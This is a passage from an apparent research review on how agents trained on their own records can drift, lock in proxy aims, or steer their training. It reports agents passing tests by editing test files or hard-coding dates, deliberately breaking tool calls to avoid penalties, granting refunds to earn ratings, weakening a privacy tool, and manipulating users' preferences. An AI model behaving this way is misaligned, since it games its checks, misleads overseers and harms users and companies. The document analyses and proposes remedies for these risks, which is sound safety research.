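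More attempts per task would help, but even eight attempts rarely include a success when the success rate is very low. Developers sometimes remove such tasks before the agent tries them, to save computation. The method in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) skips tasks on which all attempts would probably get the same reward. It repeats this selection in each pass through the data, because a task that the agent always fails now may become solvable as the agent improves.

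### Incentives that a learner cannot see

The agent benefits immediately from a discarded record, but the benefits of changing the world usually come later, in attempts that ordinary training treats as separate. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a learner will exploit such delayed benefits even though its designers intended it to consider only the present.

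"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's inputs that the learner's own outputs cause. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions makes collisions rarer. A learner has an incentive to cause a shift if the shift would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn to cause the shift more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed otherwise.

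A learner that is too weak or has had too little training may also fail to act on a revealed incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests", problems so simple that a learner should act on any incentive it can detect.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both then gives an average loss of 2 per round. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its loss but removes the loss of 1 on the first, for a total of about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't learn to do this, because in each round it treats the variance as fixed and moves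 the second prediction back towards zero.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only its current reward and defect. Cooperating here means giving up present reward to improve its future situation, which the designers wanted to avoid.

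### How selecting among learners reveals the incentive

Standard gradient-based learners passed both tests without further selection. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. With large populations, learners often failed the tests, although neither the rewards nor the inner training rule had changed. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that has been cooperating meets better conditions, so it can have higher rewards when the outer loop compares learners. The loop then copies its parameters, including its tendency to cooperate.

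Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms and test each separately. One is that the outer loop optimizes rewards over a longer period. To test this, they replaced population-based training with a policy-gradient method that maximized total reward over each interval. Cooperation appeared only when an interval lasted more than one step.

The other mechanism is a correlation between the learner's current and past actions, which can cause failure even without an outer loop. In the experiment, a Q-learning agent had a discount factor of zero and took a random action in 10 per cent of steps. In 10 of 30 runs, it ended up cooperating most of the time. When its estimate for defecting rises above its estimate for cooperating, the agent starts to defect. The first defection earns +0.5, but each further one earns −0.5 because the previous action was also a defection. The estimate for defecting then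 falls, and the agent goes back to cooperating. The agent's behaviour determines which rewards are averaged into each estimate, so the two estimates stay close together.

Some of these runs continued to fail for 50,000 steps, but only when the agent started with one bad memory of defecting and a cooperative first situation. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but not how often the problem would occur in practice.

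### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple model of news recommendation with ten types of users and ten types of articles. A small neural network learned to predict which article a user would click, and used its predictions to choose the top article. Users became more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top, and returned more often if they liked the top article. The system could therefore become more accurate by learning what users wanted, by changing their interests, or by keeping only the users who were easy to predict.

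In 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated. A recommender might change its audience simply by being more accurate, so it is more informative to compare systems at equal accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, systems with population-based training caused larger shifts than ordinary ones with the same accuracy, but below that level they caused smaller shifts.

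The simulation assumes how recommendations affect users, so it provides no evidence about how easily real readers change. The pattern also held only if the user types were about equally common at the start and the mix of users could change faster than their interests.

### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners among several copies of an environment. If a learner improves one copy at its own expense, another learner gets the benefit, so the first no longer looks better than its rivals. In the unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, but in a population of ten learners with selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time.

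In the news simulation, swapping did not noticeably reduce the shifts in systems with population-based training. Its main effect was to make learning harder for systems without that training. The copies became less alike as their users changed, so the right prediction in one could be wrong in another.

No one appears to have published a replication of these experiments with language models, so the evidence comes from very small learners. But developers of language models also select among versions. Suppose they try two versions of the coding agent on separate groups of code bases for six months and keep the one that passes more tests. If one version fills its code bases with date parsers that it handles well, its later tasks become easier, and developers may keep it for that reason. Moving the versions between code bases every week would expose both to the same parsers. This should work better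 if the code bases are similar, because a version that has to adapt to a new code base every week may do worse for unrelated reasons.

Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves little time for such effects to build up within one update. Longer A/B tests that measure how many edits survive could in principle reward them, but Jackson and colleagues do not report seeing this.

### A habit or an attempt to steer

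Deliberate influence requires more than either of these mechanisms, because the agent must connect its present behaviour with how training will change it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, discuss this requirement as situational awareness, the ability to apply knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing actions. This includes knowledge of which algorithms and data people are probably using for training. Situational awareness comes in degrees and doesn't imply consciousness. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found that language models can deliberately influence their own reinforcement learning if researchers have specially prepared them to do it.

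A model that knows facts about its training may not use them. Ngo and colleagues report that a 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of a set of difficult questions about its own situation, but they are mainly concerned with models that use such knowledge unprompted. Recognizing a simulation is also easier than planning around training. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then behaves differently. A model could learn to do this from small differences between the two environments, without knowing how records of its behavior are used to update it.

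Jackson and colleagues' published evidence doesn't establish their claim that Composer "figured out" the discarding rule and broke its calls deliberately. Composer broke its calls on hard tasks, but the earlier calculation shows that ordinary updates would also produce broken calls mainly on those tasks. The pattern therefore fits both a learned habit and an intention.

Broken calls can also have a simpler cause. In early training runs for *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), the software returned an error message after an invalid tool call and let the agent continue. After about 40 updates, a small model often began making many malformed calls, which crashed the training. The developers then ended each attempt at the first invalid call and treated it as a format violation. The problem had appeared even though the software didn't discard the attempts, so a rising number of broken calls doesn't by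 itself mean that the agent is avoiding penalties.

Several observations would help to separate these explanations:

| Observation | Lost skill | Learned habit | Attempt to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken calls on easy tasks | Common | Rare | Rare |
| First appearance | During training | After updates under the discarding rule | Possibly as soon as the agent learns of the rule |
| A copy with frozen parameters reads that broken calls now count as failures | Little change | Little change | Fewer broken calls |

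The last test is the most useful because the agent is frozen, so new reinforcement cannot explain a change in its behaviour. Suppose the agent breaks 15 per cent of its calls on hard tasks. If the rate stays near 15 per cent whatever the agent reads about the rule, a habit is the better explanation. If the rate falls to 2 per cent when the agent reads that broken calls count as failures, and returns to 15 per cent when it reads that the pipeline discards them, the agent is using information about training.

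Neither result would be conclusive. The agent may take any mention of broken calls as an instruction to avoid them, so developers should also test a warning about broken calls that doesn't mention training. The agent may also disbelieve what it reads, and then an attempt to steer its training data would look like a habit. Its written reasoning can help, but Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave plausible explanations that left out the shortcut they had used.

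A deliberate action can also become a habit over time. If an agent once broke a call on purpose and avoided a penalty, later updates could make the action more likely even when the agent no longer reasons about it. A test late in training might then find only the habit, so developers would need to test versions saved around the time the behaviour first appeared.

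## Can the loop shift or lock in what an agent pursues?

In a simple model, the loop can both shift and lock in what an agent pursues. Experiments have found that agents often become less safe as they learn from their own records, but none of the experiments described here separates the loop's effect from the damage that ordinary fine-tuning can do. Much of what they measured is also that agents refuse harmful requests less often, which can happen without a change in what they pursue.

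### Telling an aim from a skill or a habit

Suppose developers want the coding agent to fix the bug, but can easily measure only whether the tests pass. Passing the tests is then a proxy, a measurable target that usually but not always matches what the developers want. If the agent starts leaving some bugs unfixed, it may have become worse at programming, picked up a bad habit, or begun to pursue the proxy instead of the intended target.

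Ngo and colleagues distinguish capability misgeneralization, in which an agent acts incompetently in new situations, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In one of their examples, an agent was rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good plan. Keys outnumbered boxes in the test, but the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. Training had not favoured opening boxes over collecting keys as a goal, because the same behaviour served both.

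A similar test for the coding agent needs new tasks on which the target and the proxy call for different actions. For example, a project's test may contain the same mistake as the program and so expect the wrong date. An agent that aims to fix the bug would correct the program and report the faulty test, while one that aims to pass the test would have the program return the wrong date.

One such task can't rule out a habit, so the tasks should differ in which shortcuts work. In one, the agent can edit the test file. In another, that file is protected, but the agent can add a special case for the exact date the test uses. In a third, it can switch off the failing test in a settings file.

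| What changed | Tasks where target and proxy agree | Tasks where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The agent fixes fewer bugs | It often neither fixes the bug nor passes the tests |
| Habit | Little change | It uses one familiar shortcut, even where that shortcut no longer works |
| Aim | Little change | It uses whichever shortcut makes the tests pass |

Developers can also tell the agent to fix the bug and ignore the tests. If it succeeds, it still has the skill.

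Here, "aim" means a pattern of choices. Ngo and colleagues use a stricter notion, an internally represented goal, which an agent has if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. They consider it an open question how much current models plan this way. Even so, the right remedy depends on whether an agent lacks skill or has the wrong aim. Teaching an agent to predict consequences better should reduce incompetence, but it may also help an agent with the wrong aim pursue it more effectively. For example, a coding agent that learned more about test software would know more ways to pass tests without fixing the code.

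An agent's aim shifts when training on data it gathered itself changes what it pursues. The shift is temporary if training on more of that data reverses it. The shift is locked in if more of that data would not reverse it but broader data would. If broader data would not reverse it either, the problem has another cause, most likely the reward.

### How lock-in could happen

The argument for lock-in has six steps:

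1. In most attempts, fixing the bug and passing the tests go together, so both aims earn the same reward.
2. Only attempts in which they disagree can teach the agent the difference.
3. The agent's choices affect how often disagreements occur.
4. An agent that mostly pursues the proxy meets fewer of them. If their share falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent, 10,000 attempts contain 50 disagreements instead of 500.
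5. When the two disagree, the reward favours fixing the bug.
6. With so few corrections, the agent never returns to the intended target.

The fourth step could happen if the agent chooses which bug reports to work on. It may prefer reports with thorough tests and close reports with vague tests, even though vague tests are the most likely to pass while the bug remains.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. Let $m$ be the share of attempts in which the agent pursues the target, and $d$ the share of attempts in which target and proxy disagree. Let $g$ be how much more reward the target earns in a disagreement, and $c$ how much more the proxy earns the rest of the time. In the simple softmax policy, now with one score for each aim, the expected gradient on the gap between the scores is

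$$m(1-m)\,\big[d\,g-(1-d)\,c\big]$$

If $c$ is zero, the gradient favours the target whenever there are any disagreements. With $g=1$ and a step size of 1, an agent that pursues the target in 10 per cent of attempts needs about 270 updates to reach 50 per cent when $d$ is 5 per cent, and about 2,700 when $d$ is 0.5 per cent. The agent still recovers with a tenth of the corrections, but it takes ten times as long.

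Lock-in requires something that pushes the agent away from the target. Suppose that aiming only at the tests saves time, which is worth 0.01 in reward when target and proxy agree. If they disagree in 5 per cent of cases, pursuing the target still earns about 0.04 more reward on average, so the agent moves toward it. If they disagree in only 0.5 per cent, pursuing the target earns about 0.005 less, and the agent moves away from it.

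The share of disagreements could instead depend on the agent, rising steadily from 0.5 per cent when it always pursues the proxy to 5 per cent when it always pursues the target. The two pressures then balance when the agent pursues the target in about 11 per cent of attempts. Above that point, training on its own records moves it toward the target, and below it, toward the proxy. An agent that pursues the target in 5 per cent of attempts would therefore do so less often with every round. This is lock-in by the definition above, because the same reward would bring the agent back to the target if developers assigned its bug reports so that 5 per cent of attempts were disagreements.

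In this model, an agent that begins near the target stays there, so the loop does not start the shift. Something else has to push the agent below 11 per cent, such as a few weeks when reviewers miss most of the shortcuts. The loop then preserves the shift even after the reviewers improve.

Small batches can have a similar effect even when the shortcut isn't rewarded. Once the agent rarely pursues the target, it can stop pursuing it altogether by chance, just as it can lose other rare strategies. This is more likely when there are fewer cases where the target and the shortcut disagree.

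### Which premises hold

The fifth premise is the most likely to fail. If the project's tests alone determine the reward, the agent earns reward for passing them even when they disagree with the intended goal, so 500 such cases would teach it to pursue the proxy faster than 50 would. Broader data scored by the same tests wouldn't help. The argument for lock-in therefore applies only if the reward depends on a better measure than the proxy, such as a reviewer's judgment or hidden tests.

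The judge also has to be right often enough. Suppose reviewers catch a share $\rho$ of the shortcuts. When they catch one, fixing the bug earns 1 more than the shortcut, and when they miss it, the shortcut earns 1 more. The average advantage of fixing the bug is then

$$g=\rho-(1-\rho)=2\rho-1$$

If reviewers catch 40 per cent, 200 of 500 disagreements correct the agent and 300 mislead it. Fewer disagreements would then slow the shift to the proxy.

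The agent may also have little effect on how often disagreements occur. If developers assign every task and write every test, it cannot avoid tasks with weak tests. An agent that looks for shortcuts may even make disagreements more common, because it leaves more bugs unfixed in code that passes the tests, and good reviewers then make more corrections. Disagreements can also become less common because the agent has improved. If it learns to write thorough tests before it starts, passing them becomes better evidence that the bug is gone.

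When the reward depends only on results, it is roughly true that only disagreements between the two aims can separate them. But a reviewer who reads the code can prefer a general correction to a special case even when both work on every file tested so far. Training on other tasks could also strengthen or weaken the intended aim without any disagreement about dates, because training a network on one task can change its choices on others.

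### Models that train on tasks they invent

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured what happens to safety when language-model agents improve themselves. One method they studied is Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. A Python interpreter checks the answers, and the model uses no outside training examples. The table shows results before and after this training. The last column gives the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused, and the other columns give the percentage of safe responses.

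| Original model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen (refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every figure fell, though some only slightly. The fall from 64.0 to 59.5 per cent on HarmBench, for example, is 18 of 400 requests. On RedCode-Gen, the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing one. The decline was gradual in separate runs of 200 training steps, with a safety test every ten steps.

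Shao and colleagues examined the tasks and solutions that the smaller coding model had produced and found ordinary programming and nothing harmful. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model to imitate all the correct solutions from the self-training run. That copy scored 52.25 per cent on HarmBench, compared with 63.5 for the self-trained model and 70.5 for the original.

Training once on a fixed set of harmless solutions reduced the model's safety more than gathering data and learning from it round by round. Of all the comparisons in these studies, this one comes closest to separating the loop from ordinary fine-tuning, and it is evidence against blaming the loop. Shao and colleagues take it as a sign that the pressure to optimize may be a main cause. But the comparison changed the training method and removed the failed attempts at the same time, and both models learned from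 data from the same run. A cleaner control would train a third copy, by the same method, on an equal number of attempts by a different model. If that copy lost as much safety, the source of the data would not matter.

The results also leave it unclear what the model is pursuing. A model that has practised only coding may answer a request for malware because it has lost the habit of refusing. Shao and colleagues found a similar change in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks suited to its current ability. After this training, it carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused. It completed the unsafe action on 55.3 per cent of risky tasks, up from 39.5 per cent. But its success rate on ordinary word-processing tasks also rose, from 4.4 to 31.8 per cent, so part of the increase in unsafe actions may come from the agent getting better at completing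 tasks in general.

Training on harmless data is also a mild case. Shao and colleagues contrast their findings with emergent misalignment, in which models that other researchers deliberately fine-tuned on insecure code misbehaved in unrelated areas. A coding agent could produce such examples itself. If it learns to pass tests by adding special cases, its rewarded records fill up with code that only appears to work, and training on them might also change how it behaves outside of tests. Absolute-Zero does not test this, because a Python interpreter checked the solutions and the data contained no obvious misconduct.

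### Refunds for good ratings

Some agents improve without any change to their parameters. They store notes on past tasks and read the relevant ones before starting a new task. This closely resembles the data-gathering loop because the agent's actions determine the records that shape its later behaviour. However, developers can reverse it by deleting the notes.

One of Shao and colleagues' experiments tests fairly directly whether such an agent pursues its target or a proxy for it. A customer-service agent had notes showing that refunds had earned high ratings and explanations of company policy had earned low ones. When a customer only asked about the exchange policy, the agent issued a refund. The proxy was the rating, and the target was to answer the question without wasting the company's money.

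The researchers wrote 40 cases of this kind in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one run, Gemini-2.5-Pro acted against the interests of the user or the company in 39 of them and GPT-5 in 14. Without the notes, no model did so in any of the cases. Stakes also mattered, as Claude-4-Sonnet told a user with a gunshot wound to go to hospital even though its notes associated that advice with low ratings.

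Because the researchers wrote the notes, these cases show how agents use a misleading record, but not that an agent would build one itself. A smaller simulation let the notes build up over 100 conversations. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B, behaved safely until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its performance on a safety test had collapsed. One highly rated shortcut can therefore change later behaviour quickly, at least in an agent that consults its past successes. But an agent that reads ratings as advice may be adopting a rule of thumb instead of a lasting aim, and the safety test had only ten questions.

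### Harmless notes and harmful requests

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that gathered notes only from harmless web and household tasks. They compared a memory that the agent kept adding to with one built in advance and then frozen. As a control, they removed the notes and lengthened the instructions by the same amount, because long prompts can change a model's behaviour on their own. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks on which the agent behaved unsafely, averaged over the five models with reported results for every condition.

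| Harmful tasks | No notes | Frozen notes | Growing notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (BrowserART) | 41.2 | 52.8 | 53.4 | 42.6 |
| Household (SafeAgentBench) | 23.3 | 30.8 | 29.9 | 22.7 |

The extra length made little difference, so the harm must come from the notes' content. Frozen notes did about as much harm as growing ones, which suggests the harm doesn't require a continuing loop. This comparison is rough because the two memory systems store different kinds of notes and use different settings. Zhao and colleagues did not test notes written by a different agent on the same tasks, so their results don't show whether it matters that the agent learned from its own notes.

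The notes also turned some safe responses into unsafe ones. Most of the notes in these cases described how to get things done, such as opening a container and putting something in it, but contained no guidance on when to stop. In some cases, the notes only helped the agent format its answer correctly, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. These agents had gained a skill, so their earlier apparent caution was partly an inability to do the task. Such formatting help explained 39 per cent of the cases for Claude-4.5-Sonnet on household tasks.

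In one run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe behaviour on a set of web tasks rose from about 52 to just over 55 per cent. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a lasting decline in safety that shows no sign of correcting itself. However, the increase amounts to only about 20 of the 657 test cases, and one run is not enough to distinguish a slow drift from an early rise that levelled off.

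### Paired agents and selected failures

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tries to trace individual failures to what an agent has learned. The benchmark simulates a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. The assistant first works on ordinary tasks and can rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then switch off this learning and test the assistant on new tasks, alongside a copy that never made updates. If the assistant fails and the copy doesn't, another language model judges whether one of the updates led to the failure.

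One assistant, for example, changed a tool that hid sensitive details by default so that it hid them only on request. The change may have been convenient for the task at hand, but it created a privacy risk in every later task that used the tool. An agent can do harm in this way even though its underlying model still pursues the same things.

Across three models, the learning assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their twins failed none. The zero largely reflects how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They kept tests that the twin had passed, then revised them to find versions that only the learning assistant failed. For example, suppose two identical agents each fail 30 per cent of tests at random. If we keep only the tests that one of them passed, that agent's recorded failure rate is zero, while the other's is still 30 per cent.

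Das and colleagues also report results for all 3,435 test versions they tried. The learning assistants failed 1,105 of these (32 per cent) and the twins failed 833 (24 per cent). This 8-point gap is a better guide to the size of the effect than the 44-point gap on the selected tests, although it still comes from a search for failures. Many versions are revisions of the same task, so they provide less statistical evidence than 3,435 separate tests would.

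The twin shows what happens without any updates, but not whether updates from the assistant's own experience are worse than equally long updates that another agent wrote while doing the same tasks. Das and colleagues acknowledge that blaming a particular update would require a twin that lacked only that update.

### Can later training undo the change?

There are good reasons to expect that an agent can often recover from a bad aim it acquired early. An outside reward keeps correcting the agent as long as the reward favours the intended aim and the relevant cases keep appearing, much as retraining can recover a stable signal of video quality. Networks also forget earlier training. Self-training weakened the habit of refusing that these models had learned in safety training, and a bad aim acquired early could weaken in the same way. Behaviour that depends on a faulty reward rule can change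 once developers correct the rule, as Cursor did when it began to count Composer's broken calls as failures.

The direct evidence is limited but mostly favourable. Self-training lowered the 7-billion-parameter Absolute-Zero model's score on HarmBench from 64.0 to 59.5 per cent. Shao and colleagues then trained the model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers, which raised the score to 62.75 per cent. They call this insufficient because it did not restore the original level, but the remaining difference is five requests out of 400, which could easily be chance.

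Instructions worked less well. Shao and colleagues told a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions. The agent's refusal rate for malicious code had fallen from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent after it acquired the notes, and the instruction raised the rate only to 66.9 per cent. In the cases about ratings, a similar instruction reduced harmful choices from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent on average. Deleting the notes would eliminate the problem, but it would also erase what the agent had learned about programming.

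Zhao and colleagues added harmful tasks to the experience that their agents gathered. Notes about refusing such tasks largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, even when the memory also contained notes about carrying them out. Broader data can therefore counteract the decline in safety, but here it also made the agents refuse too often, so they completed fewer harmless tasks.

Harmless experience did not restore safety and broader experience helped, which seems to meet half of the definition of lock-in. But the researchers, not the agents, had excluded harmful requests from the first set of tasks, and an agent that never receives a harmful request cannot learn from one, whatever its policy. To demonstrate lock-in, an experiment would have to offer both kinds of task and show that the agent's own choices kept it away from the ones that would have corrected it, which none of these studies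 did.

### When the agent changes the person who judges it

In the cases so far, the intended target stayed fixed while the agent moved away from it. If success depends on what a user prefers, the agent can also change the target by influencing those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. It represents the person by a changeable state $\theta_t$, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and which determines the reward $R_{\theta_t}$ the person would assign to what the system does.

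In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later exposure +100. His ratings therefore add up to 0 after two exposures and +100 after three. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him when it plans at least three steps ahead.

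Using only Bob's initial preferences does not fully solve the problem. If he is a conspiracy theorist when the developers measure what he wants, the best policy by that measure is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again later may not help, because while he is still a conspiracy theorist he will sincerely ask for more of the same. Retraining on his latest ratings then reinforces what the system is already doing.

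An assistant that maximizes a person's initial preferences can lead the person to abandon them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet. His assistant encourages him, and once he is a poet he hates it. The result still satisfies his original preferences, so the assistant keeps urging him on.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and find a problem with each:

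| What the system maximizes | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's rating at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's final rating of everything | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Ratings by the initial preferences | These can become locked in, and the person may end up miserable |
| Ratings by the preferences the person would have had without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on that course, and may still change them in unwanted ways |
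| Ratings at each moment, if preferences develop as they would have without the system | Doing almost nothing may be the only option left |
| The rating of the next step only | Influence that pays immediately still pays |
| Ratings by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still move the person away from it |
| An outcome that no possible version of the person rates below having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

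Shortening an agent's planning horizon is only a partial remedy. It rules out slowly persuading people over time, but it can also lead the agent to ignore delayed harm. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that shows clickbait because each item gets an immediate click. It would stop if it took into account the trust it was losing.

The same thing could happen to the coding agent's users. Suppose a user at first wants a short explanation with each correction so she can check the agent's work. If the agent leaves the explanations out, she rates it lower for a few weeks. If she then stops checking and comes to value speed, her ratings recover and may end up higher than before. Because her ratings now favor leaving out explanations, collecting more of them would give developers no reason to change the agent.

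Whether this is a loss depends partly on values. She may have been worn down, or she may reasonably have learned to trust the agent. Developers could consult her earlier ratings, or ratings from people who have never used the agent, but they would still have to decide whose standard to apply. The definition of lock-in assumes that broader data would lead back to the right aim, but here people can disagree about which aim is right.

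These examples are deliberately simple and use invented rewards, and Carroll and colleagues did not train a system on real people. The examples prove that the incentives exist under certain objectives, but they don't show that those incentives have affected any particular product. The researchers do consider flattery by chatbots and clickbait in recommender systems consistent with their analysis. Ordinary training from human ratings resembles the objective based on a final rating, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

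## How can the loop be measured and interrupted?

Developers can measure the loop by logging how likely each action was and which records they discarded, and by testing the agent on tasks it had no part in choosing. They can interrupt it by making the agent take actions it has neglected, asking an expert to label the situations the agent reaches, or training on data from another source. All of these methods have drawbacks. For example, training on another agent's data can make the agent less skilled.

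### What to record

Whenever the agent acts, the log should record the probability that it would choose each available action. Without these probabilities, a log with no program runs could come from an agent that runs programs once in 2,000 attempts or from one that never does.

For a language model, this probability is hard to calculate directly because multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one exact text, and the coding agent can write a command to run the program in many ways. Developers can instead save each version of the agent and draw, say, 500 fresh replies from it in the same situation. If 10 of them run the program, the probability is about 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. The replies need the same sampling settings as the original attempts because many systems drop the least likely tokens before drawing one. An action that has a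 probability of 2 per cent in the network may therefore have a probability of zero once those tokens are dropped.

Developers should also log every discarded record, with the reason and the result. Suppose the coding agent starts by running the program in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the ten-minute rule removes 60 of these. Of the 40 that remain, 20 pass the tests, so running the program looks worse than answering immediately, which succeeds 55 per cent of the time. But if 42 of the 60 discarded attempts also passed, running the program actually succeeded 62 per cent of the time. Developers can find this out only if they grade the attempts they don't train on.

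Measuring coverage requires a separate count for each kind of task in every round. An agent may run programs in 10 per cent of all attempts but never on date problems, and the overall figure would not show the gap.

Finally, developers need a fixed test set that the agent did not gather, because the agent's own records can misrepresent how well it is doing. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) measured this error in simulations. The model's true AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.84. It appeared to be 0.68 when outcomes were available mainly for cases that were hard to predict, and 0.91 when they were available mainly for easy cases. A coding agent that avoids difficult bug reports would similarly look better in its own records than it is.

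Some test tasks should begin partway through, with a program's output already in the record. If every task starts from the beginning, an agent that never runs programs will never show whether it can still read their output.

### An exploration floor

An exploration floor is a minimum share of attempts in which the agent has to take a certain action, whatever its policy favours. Suppose the coding agent has almost stopped running the program first, and the developers force it to do so in 2 per cent of 10,000 attempts. This gives 200 checks of the neglected option. If its success rate is $p$, the standard error is

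$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{200}}\le 0.035$$

A difference of 0.1 from the usual option is nearly three times the standard error, so an ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level would detect it about 80 per cent of the time. If each pass earns one unit of reward and running the program is worse by 0.1, the agent loses about 20 units during the checks. If running it is better by 0.1, the agent gains 20 units during the checks and can gain 0.1 on every later attempt.

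Smaller differences take more checks to detect. A difference of 0.05 requires about 800 checks for the same reliability, and these lose 40 units in total if the option is worse. The checks also have to address the same question. If the developers spread 200 checks over 50 kinds of task, each kind gets only four, and the estimate for each kind has a standard error of up to 0.25.

Forcing one choice at the start of an attempt is usually better than adding random actions throughout. With a 2 per cent chance of a random action at each of 50 steps, 64 per cent of attempts would contain at least one, but a strategy that needs three particular unusual steps in a row would almost never appear. Entropy control, described earlier, also keeps an agent's choices varied, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum for any particular action.

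A floor measures how well an option works for the current agent. An agent that ignores program output, like the self-locked agents described earlier, would pass no more often in the forced attempts, so running programs would look useless. To avoid this mistake, developers can give a stronger model the output from some of these attempts. If that model succeeds much more often, the option is good and the agent needs practice at using it, perhaps with a correction such as AREW.

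Random actions may be unacceptable once an agent works on live systems. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) point out in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* that learning through interaction with the real world can be unsafe or unethical. If the program sends invoices or deletes old records, 200 forced runs could do far more harm than the loss of 20 units of reward suggests.

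A simulation can often replace the live test. The coding agent can work on a copy of the code with invented data, where a bad run wastes only computing time. But the simulation covers only what its designers put into it and will probably not reproduce how users react to a correction.

Human review can replace random actions when a person can find out the outcome without the agent acting. For example, engineers could investigate 200 of the bug reports that the agent closed. If one closed report in 100 was genuine, they would find two on average, but about 13 per cent of the time they would find none. Review would not help the lender from earlier, because the only way to find out whether a rejected applicant would repay is to make the loan.

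Sometimes the random alternative is ordinary practice. Corbin and colleagues studied models that predict the results of blood tests and are used to advise doctors against ordering tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, the hospital never gets those results. They proposed withholding the advice at random in, for example, 5 per cent of the cases where doctors would otherwise receive it. The doctor then orders the test as before, so exploring means doing some unnecessary blood tests.

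### Weighting the rare records

Forced attempts make up a small part of the data, so developers need to weight them correctly. Suppose a log comes from a policy $\mu$, and we want to know the average reward of another policy $\pi$ in the same situation. If $r(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$, then

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)=\sum_a\mu(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,r(a)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the log in which each reward counts $\pi(a)/\mu(a)$ times. This is importance weighting.

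To estimate what would happen if the agent always ran the program, we set $\pi(a)=1$ for that action. If the agent ran the program in 2 per cent of 10,000 logged attempts, each of those 200 records gets a weight of $1/0.02=50$, so together they represent all 10,000 attempts. If 120 of the 200 checks pass, the estimated pass rate is $120\times 50/10{,}000=0.6$.

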